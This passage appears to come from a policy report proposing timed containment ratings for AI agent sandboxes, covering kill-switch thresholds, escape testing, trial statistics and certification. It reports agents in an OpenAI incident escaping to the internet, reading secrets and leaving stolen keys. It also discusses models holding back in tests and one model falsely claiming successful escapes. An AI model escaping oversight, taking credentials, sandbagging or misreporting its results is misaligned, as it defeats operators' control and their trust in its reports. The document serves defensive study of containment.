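If pausing one agent needlessly costs $2,000 and waiting during a real escape costs $200,000, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of a real escape is above 2,000 ÷ 202,000, or about 1%. The operator should therefore pause the agent automatically, even though more than nine in ten alarms are false. If the only available switch halts all of the company's training, at a cost of $10 million, the threshold rises to about 98%, and the operator should nearly always wait for a person to decide.

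Stopping an escaping agent quickly depends heavily on being able to halt a small part of the work with little disruption. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training on 20 July, and that reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release stayed paused for two weeks. OpenAI was responding to a real breach, but few companies would let a program order a shutdown of that size on weak evidence. OpenAI is now developing tools that can halt work by type of agent or by evaluation, which should make a quick stop much less disruptive.

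Pausing an agent and saving its state is less disruptive than throwing its work away, because staff can let the agent carry on if the alarm was false. But pausing agents one at a time might not have helped much in July, when hundreds were sharing discoveries. A sensible system would pause a single agent on the first alarm and the whole evaluation after several related ones. OpenAI says it is building tiered responses, but it doesn't give the thresholds.

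What triggers an automatic stop matters as much as how much it shuts down. In a hacking test, crossing a fixed boundary is a better trigger than activity that looks like hacking, because nearly everything the agent does looks like hacking. An agent that has no permission to use the internet should never reach an outside address, and no agent should use a credential that nobody gave it. Alarms on events like these should rarely be false, so an operator can attach an automatic stop to them with less worry.

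Frequent false alarms could also weaken the system over time, because researchers who lose a night's work to one every week will press for a higher threshold or an exemption for their own project.

An automatic shutdown works only if a monitor raises an alarm. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* makes this point about kill switches in general, and the events of July support it. With the monitors OpenAI was running then, an automatic shutdown would have made no difference between 8 July and 19 July. On 19 July it could have saved most of five and a half hours, during which agents read the 956 secrets.

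It could have mattered most on 27 June, when an alarm did go off and people let the evaluation continue. But the people who had just judged it harmless would then have had to decide whether to restart it. After the incident of 5 July, OpenAI stopped the agents and repaired the flaw it had found. It restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. The company's new rules are meant to settle who can order a stop and who can approve a restart.

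## How could a containment rating be designed and tested?

An operator who knows how long detection and response take still needs a resistance time to compare them with. The test proposed below would measure it by combining methods already used on safes, doors and AI models. Nobody has run this test, and all the figures on its sample label are invented.

### Freezing the product

Testers first freeze everything that affects containment: software versions, settings, network rules, credentials and any service the agent can reach. They then test it all as one unit. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021) has the same rule for doors, windows and walls. A product earns a rating only if every part reaches the test level, and the result applies only to the system as tested.

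A product's name doesn't identify a sandbox precisely enough to rate it. METR's *Isolation Levels*, a guide to software for running AI evaluations, describes two levels, "standard" and "strict", and explains that the strict level works differently in different setups. A strict sandbox runs on a software substitute for the kernel at one installation and in a microVM at another. If a task needs a graphics chip, the operator can allow one at the strict level, but that part of the sandbox then runs as an ordinary container on the host's own kernel. A single rating for "strict" would therefore cover three quite different barriers.

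METR also warns that some tools, such as web search, may run on the model provider's computers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. Testers who froze only the sandbox would miss that route.

The testers identify the frozen product by computing a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file or a setting. The maker then hands over full documentation and source code, as lockmakers do for GSA's testers. RAND recommends similar access at level 3 of its security scheme, where an elite, well-funded outside team attacks the system and can see its design and code.

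Before the timed trials begin, the testers search for flaws with a fixed amount of effort, say 400 expert hours and ten billion tokens. If they find a way out, the maker has to fix it and submit a new version. Without this search, a product could earn a long rating because no agent in the timed trials happened to look where the flaw was.

### Choosing an attacker that will actually try

ASTM defines a threat by the number of attackers, their tools and the sophistication of the attack. For an AI attacker, sophistication covers the model's version, its token budget and the software around it. The agents in SandboxEscapeBench had only two tools, one for running commands and one for submitting an answer. A rating should use a stronger attacker, with a lasting memory, a library of security references and notes shared between its copies, because real attackers will build these. The attacker should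 also get the product's documentation, since much sandbox software is public.

A serious objection is that the model may hold back, most simply by refusing. Marchand and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 refused at the outset on 4 of 18 tasks but used refusal language at some point in about 46% of its attempts. Testers who checked only the first reply would miss most of this. Testers need a version of the model with its refusals switched off, which they usually have to request from the developer.

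A model might also try less hard than it could without saying so. To check for this, testers can plant a known weakness in some copies of the sandbox and mix these control trials in with the real ones. If the agents escape from 19 of 20 weakened copies, they are making an effort in at least those trials. If they escape from only five, their failure to escape the real product is very weak evidence that it is secure.

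Control trials with planted weaknesses can't rule out that a model is holding back, because it could recognise and exploit those weaknesses while ignoring new ones. Adding a second model from another developer would help, as would a human team, since all three are unlikely to hold back in the same way.

### An outer barrier and a clear definition of failure

Testers need to keep an agent confined even after it escapes the barrier under test. Marchand and colleagues did this by putting each container inside a virtual machine with no known flaws. The outer barrier has to be stronger than the one being tested, which is easy to arrange for an ordinary container but much harder for a good microVM. Testing a microVM may require a separate machine with no network link to anything valuable.

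An agent could escape through the test equipment itself. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes controlling software that sits outside the sandbox and sends the agent's commands in. AISI says it is considering the risk that a future agent will attack that software from inside. The laboratory therefore needs its own monitors and a shutdown procedure it has already tested, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises for all such work.

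European safe grades distinguish partial from complete access, and a sandbox rating could do the same. A partial failure might be an agent reading a marked file on the host, obtaining a credential nobody gave it or reaching a forbidden address. A full failure might be the agent taking control of the host or sending a marked file to a machine that stands in for the open internet.

Testers should look for something they can check mechanically, such as a random string that exists only in the marked file, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In SandboxEscapeBench, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in about 87% of the failed attempts that the researchers examined. Features that look dangerous can also mislead testers. METR notes that one of its hardened sandboxes contains imitations of such features with no connection to the host, and it advises judging an escape test by whether the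 agent reached the host.

The testers should also count crashes separately, since some operators' software restarts a crashed sandbox automatically.

### Sixty trials and the shortest time

The testers run the attack 60 times, restoring the sandbox from a saved copy before each trial. Each trial lasts up to eight hours, not counting time when the model's service is down. Run one after another, the trials could take 20 days. With enough separate outer barriers, they could all run on the same day.

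The testers record the time of every failure and report the shortest. More trials tend to shorten this minimum. If failed attempts bring the agents no closer to escaping and every trial runs until they escape, the shortest of 100 trials will average a tenth as long as the shortest of ten. A maker could therefore get a longer minimum by paying for fewer trials. Every product should undergo the same number of trials, and the label should show that number beside the time.

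Fixed classes would also make ratings harder to inflate. The classes might be fifteen minutes, one hour and eight hours, and each sandbox would be placed in the longest class it survived in every trial without a full escape. If one group of agents got out after five hours, the sandbox would be placed in the one-hour class, and its maker couldn't advertise five hours.

### A sample label

| Line | Entry |
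|---|---|
| Product | Sandbox S, version 4.2, fingerprint 7F3A-91C2 |
| Rating | 8 hours |
| Attacker | 20 copies of model M, version 3, refusals off, full documentation |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per copy, at 100 tokens a second |
| Search before the trials | 400 expert hours and 10 billion tokens |
| Full escapes | 0 in 60 trials (true rate could be up to 5%) |
| Partial escapes | 2 in 60 trials, the quickest after 5 hours 10 minutes |
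| Crashes | 3 in 60 trials |
| Time with a known method | 40 seconds |
| Control trials | Agents escaped from 19 of 20 weakened copies |
| Monitors | Off |
| Not tested | Attacks on hardware, persuasion of staff |
| Valid | 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027 |
| Laboratory | L, chosen by the certifying body; the maker paid the fee |

The rating is the time that every trial lasted without a full escape. Like the minutes on a safe, it is a minimum.

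Each copy's budget of 50 million tokens covers both reading and writing. At 100 tokens a second, a copy can write at most 2.88 million tokens in eight hours. The rest is for reading, including rereading its own earlier work at each step.

Agents partially escaped in two of 60 trials, or about 3%, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 10%. For an operator who keeps valuable credentials inside the sandbox, a partial escape may be as bad as a full one. In that case, the relevant resistance time is at most 5 hours 10 minutes.

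To measure how long the sandbox resists a known attack, the testers restore a flaw that its maker has fixed, give the agents a working attack on it and time their escape. The measured time, 40 seconds, is a rough guide to how long the sandbox would last if somebody published a new flaw of the same kind.

The monitors are off because the rating covers only the barrier. An operator also needs to know how much time would remain after an alarm. The laboratory could record the partial escapes and run an operator's monitor on the recordings. If the first alarm came two hours into the quicker escape, the operator would have had 3 hours 10 minutes to respond.

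Such a label could create false confidence. Many people will read only "8 hours", and some will take it as a promise. RAND makes a related point that a security framework with too many fixed requirements can draw attention away from an organisation's own needs. Printing the 40 seconds as large as the eight hours would help, because few readers would mistake 40 seconds for a guarantee. But it would not help a buyer who relies on the rating in place of monitors and on-call staff.

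### What a clean record proves

If each trial has a chance p of ending in an escape, the chance of no escapes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

**p ≈ 3/n**

After 60 trials without an escape, the true escape rate could therefore still be as high as 5%. Each trial in the table uses a billion tokens (20 copies with 50 million each), at an assumed average price of $1 per million.

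| Clean trials | Highest plausible escape rate | Escapes in 1,000 comparable runs | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 150 | $20,000 |
| 60 | 5% | 50 | $60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | $300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | $3 million |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but a laboratory can't show this without many more trials. One escape in 60 trials would raise the bound from 5% to about 8%.

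In a comparable run, 20 well-briefed copies spend eight hours trying to get out. Most ordinary work involves no such attempt. If one run in 100 includes one, 1,000 runs contain ten attempts, and at a 5% escape rate the operator should expect an average of 0.5 escapes. A laboratory can't state on a label what share of runs will include an attempt, because that depends on the operator's own agents and on who is trying to hijack them.

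The trials also have to be independent. OpenAI's agents left stolen keys and working code for later agents to find, so testers must wipe everything between trials. Even then, a single model tends to try the same attacks and overlook the same weaknesses in all 60 trials. Splitting the trials between three models would cover more kinds of attacker, but each model would get only 20, which would raise the bound for any one model to 15%.

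### Why even 5% is optimistic

The bound applies to future attackers who behave like the ones in the test. It doesn't cover an attacker who arrives with a method that the testers never found. If q is the chance of facing such an attacker, and the method always works, then:

**P(escape) = q + (1 − q) × p**

Suppose q is 10%. With p at its 5% limit after 60 clean trials, the chance of escape is 14.5%. With p at its 0.1% limit after 3,000 clean trials, it is still 10.1%. The extra 2,940 trials would cost about $2.9 million and could never bring the chance of escape below 10%.

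Nobody knows q for a real sandbox, but it is clearly not zero. RAND assumes that some attackers, particularly governments, have attacks unknown to security experts. It also notes that governments routinely develop attacks in advance and reuse them.

The OpenAI breach shows how an unknown flaw could make a record of no escapes misleading. According to Green, the agents began looking for a way onto the internet around April and found one by late May. They used a chain of previously unreported flaws in the only service through which the sandbox let them reach outside. A laboratory that ran 60 eight-hour trials on that system in April might well have seen no escapes.

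More trials mostly reduce p. To reduce q, a maker has to search longer before the test, remove features that the agent doesn't need, and release fixes faster. For this reason, the label gives the size of the search. A 400-hour search will probably miss a flaw that takes 2,000 hours to find.

### What the existing schemes grade

Several published schemes already sort security or containment into levels, but none gives a resistance time.

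| Scheme | What it grades | Does time enter? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | The attackers that a whole organisation can probably stop | No hours of resistance |
| Draft standard for RAND's level 5 | The measures needed against the strongest attackers | Through the attacker, who may spend years |
| AISI's sandbox classification | Restrictions on tools, host access and network access | No |
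| METR's isolation levels | Whether a set of controls is in place | No |

RAND built its levels from expert judgement. It interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, ranging from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It then asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker. RAND generally placed each defensive measure in the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the attack it guards against. Level 2, for example, includes outside security reviews and qualified staff who are always available, and level 3 adds two independent layers of security.

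These levels have a different purpose from a timed rating. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended them to research know-how, describe their version as a tool for working out what protection an organisation needs against a given attacker. A timed rating measures how long a given protection lasts. RAND also calls its levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a maker that advertises "level 3" is using them in a way their designers didn't intend.

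RAND's levels could still define the attacker for a timed test, and a label could show both the level and the time, as LPS 1175 labels do. The levels would not fit the test perfectly, because they cover buildings, staff and suppliers as well as software.

AISI's classification grades a sandbox separately on which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox isolates the model from the host, and how far it controls the model's network access to other systems. The grades are meant to help researchers choose enough isolation for a particular evaluation. Three separate grades are more informative than one, and a timed test could add to the host and network grades how long the sandbox resisted a capable attacker. The tool grade is harder to time because a model with no tool for running code can't begin most of these attacks.

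### When disconnection is better than delay

Some people will object that a dangerous agent shouldn't be held behind a barrier that lasts only eight hours. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to RAND's level 5. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and it requires an air gap, meaning the network has no connection to any outside network. A rating in hours is almost irrelevant against such an attacker.

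Disconnection is the better choice for anything that must never get out, but it doesn't suit an agent that has to browse the web or answer email. A disconnected network can still be breached, since RAND's list of attacks includes digital access to air-gapped networks. It also still needs sandboxes. In the draft, experiments run by AI models stay in confined environments on the disconnected network, away from the weights, and somebody has to decide how strong those environments should be. Mathematical proof also leaves some work for testers. A proved component closes some attack routes, so they can spend their time on the others.

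The draft also contains a kind of delay that engineers can calculate without a test. Thiergart and colleagues put a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. Suppose that the weights take up one terabyte and the link carries one megabit a second. Copying them out would take:

**8 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 8 million seconds**

That is about 93 days, long enough for even a slow security team to notice. This is the closest equivalent in AI containment to the thickness of steel, because the delay comes from a physical limit and doesn't depend on a flaw staying hidden. But it protects only large amounts of data, since a password would cross the same link in less than a thousandth of a second. The draft also lets staff move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives, so the 93-day estimate holds only if no attacker can obtain one.

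### When should a rating expire?

The sample label is valid for three months. This period is a judgement, but a much longer one would be hard to defend. Marchand and colleagues' first published results were out of date within two months. If resistance halved every 3.6 months, as in the fastest of the earlier illustrations, a system rated at eight hours would resist for only about four and a half hours by the day its label expired.

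Some events should end a rating early. If somebody finds a working escape, the certifying body should suspend the label the same day. If a new model clearly beats the named attacker on the control trials, the laboratory should repeat the test with the new model and keep the old one as a second attacker, since newer models do worse on some tasks.

Software updates are harder to handle. ASTM requires a retest after any change to a tested design. That works for a door but could do harm with software, because an operator might delay a security fix to keep its label valid. Operators already delay fixes without that incentive. Green reports that when OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had attacked, it left a known, weeks-old kernel flaw unpatched.

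A provisional label would avoid the problem. The maker could release a security fix at once, and the laboratory would run 20 automated trials within a few days. If none of the trials ended in an escape, the label would stay valid until its normal expiry date, but it would list a possible escape rate of up to 15% instead of 5%. Any other change to the product would need the full test.

### Checking the copy in use

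A rating is little use if the operator's copy of the sandbox differs from the one the laboratory tested, as the fire doors at Grenfell Tower differed from the ones in the tests. Such differences are much easier to detect in software. At level 3, RAND recommends frequently checking a system against a "gold image", a saved copy of the correct configuration. An operator could compute the fingerprint of the running sandbox every hour and compare it with the one on the label.

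METR's software will not start an evaluation at the strict level if a required control is missing, so a careless setting stops the evaluation instead of weakening containment unnoticed. METR also tells users to start with one small run and to check what the sandbox can reach before a sensitive run. These precautions are useful because a fingerprint covers only the files and settings that someone thought to include.

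A matching fingerprint shows that the sandbox hasn't changed since it was tested, but the sandbox may still be unsafe because a flaw in it has become public since then. The operator therefore has to check the fingerprint against both the label and a current list of suspended labels.

### Who would test, and who would pay?

In a separate study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, RAND identifies four necessary elements: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. A timed test provides part of the verification. Somebody would still have to decide who needs an eight-hour sandbox and what happens to a company that uses a weaker one.

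At the assumed prices, the 60 trials, 20 control trials and ten-billion-token search would cost about $90,000. The 400 expert hours, at $125 an hour, would add $50,000. Four tests a year would therefore cost about $560,000, excluding equipment and the staff to run the trials. A large vendor could afford this, but most of the open-source projects that much agent software depends on could not. Governments or the large companies that use those projects would probably have to pay for the tests.

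If makers pay for testing, as lockmakers do under GSA's rules, they shouldn't choose the laboratory. A certifying body could collect the fee and assign the laboratory. It should also require the laboratory to register every test before starting it. A sandbox with a true escape rate of 5% per trial has less than a 5% chance of completing a 60-trial test with no escapes. If its maker could pay for ten such tests and publish only the best, the chance of getting at least one with no escapes would rise to about 38%.

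The developer of the attacking model also has an interest in the result. It may sell its own sandboxes or depend on a good rating for one it uses, and only it can supply a closed model with refusals switched off. If every test included a strong model with freely downloadable weights, the laboratory would have one attacker that no developer controls.

Makers could also build to the test by hardening their products against the habits of model M. A laboratory could keep part of the test secret, as AISI does with some of its escape tasks. It could do this by using a second model and not naming it until the test is over. It could also download the product as an ordinary customer would, instead of accepting a copy that the maker prepared.

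Publishing the results may help attackers, even if the laboratory keeps every method secret. Attackers could start with a product rated at only fifteen minutes. But hiding bad results would leave buyers relying on weak sandboxes and defeat the purpose of registering the tests. The certifying body could announce each test immediately, then give the maker a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to fix whatever the agents found. After that, it would publish the rating even if the maker had not finished.
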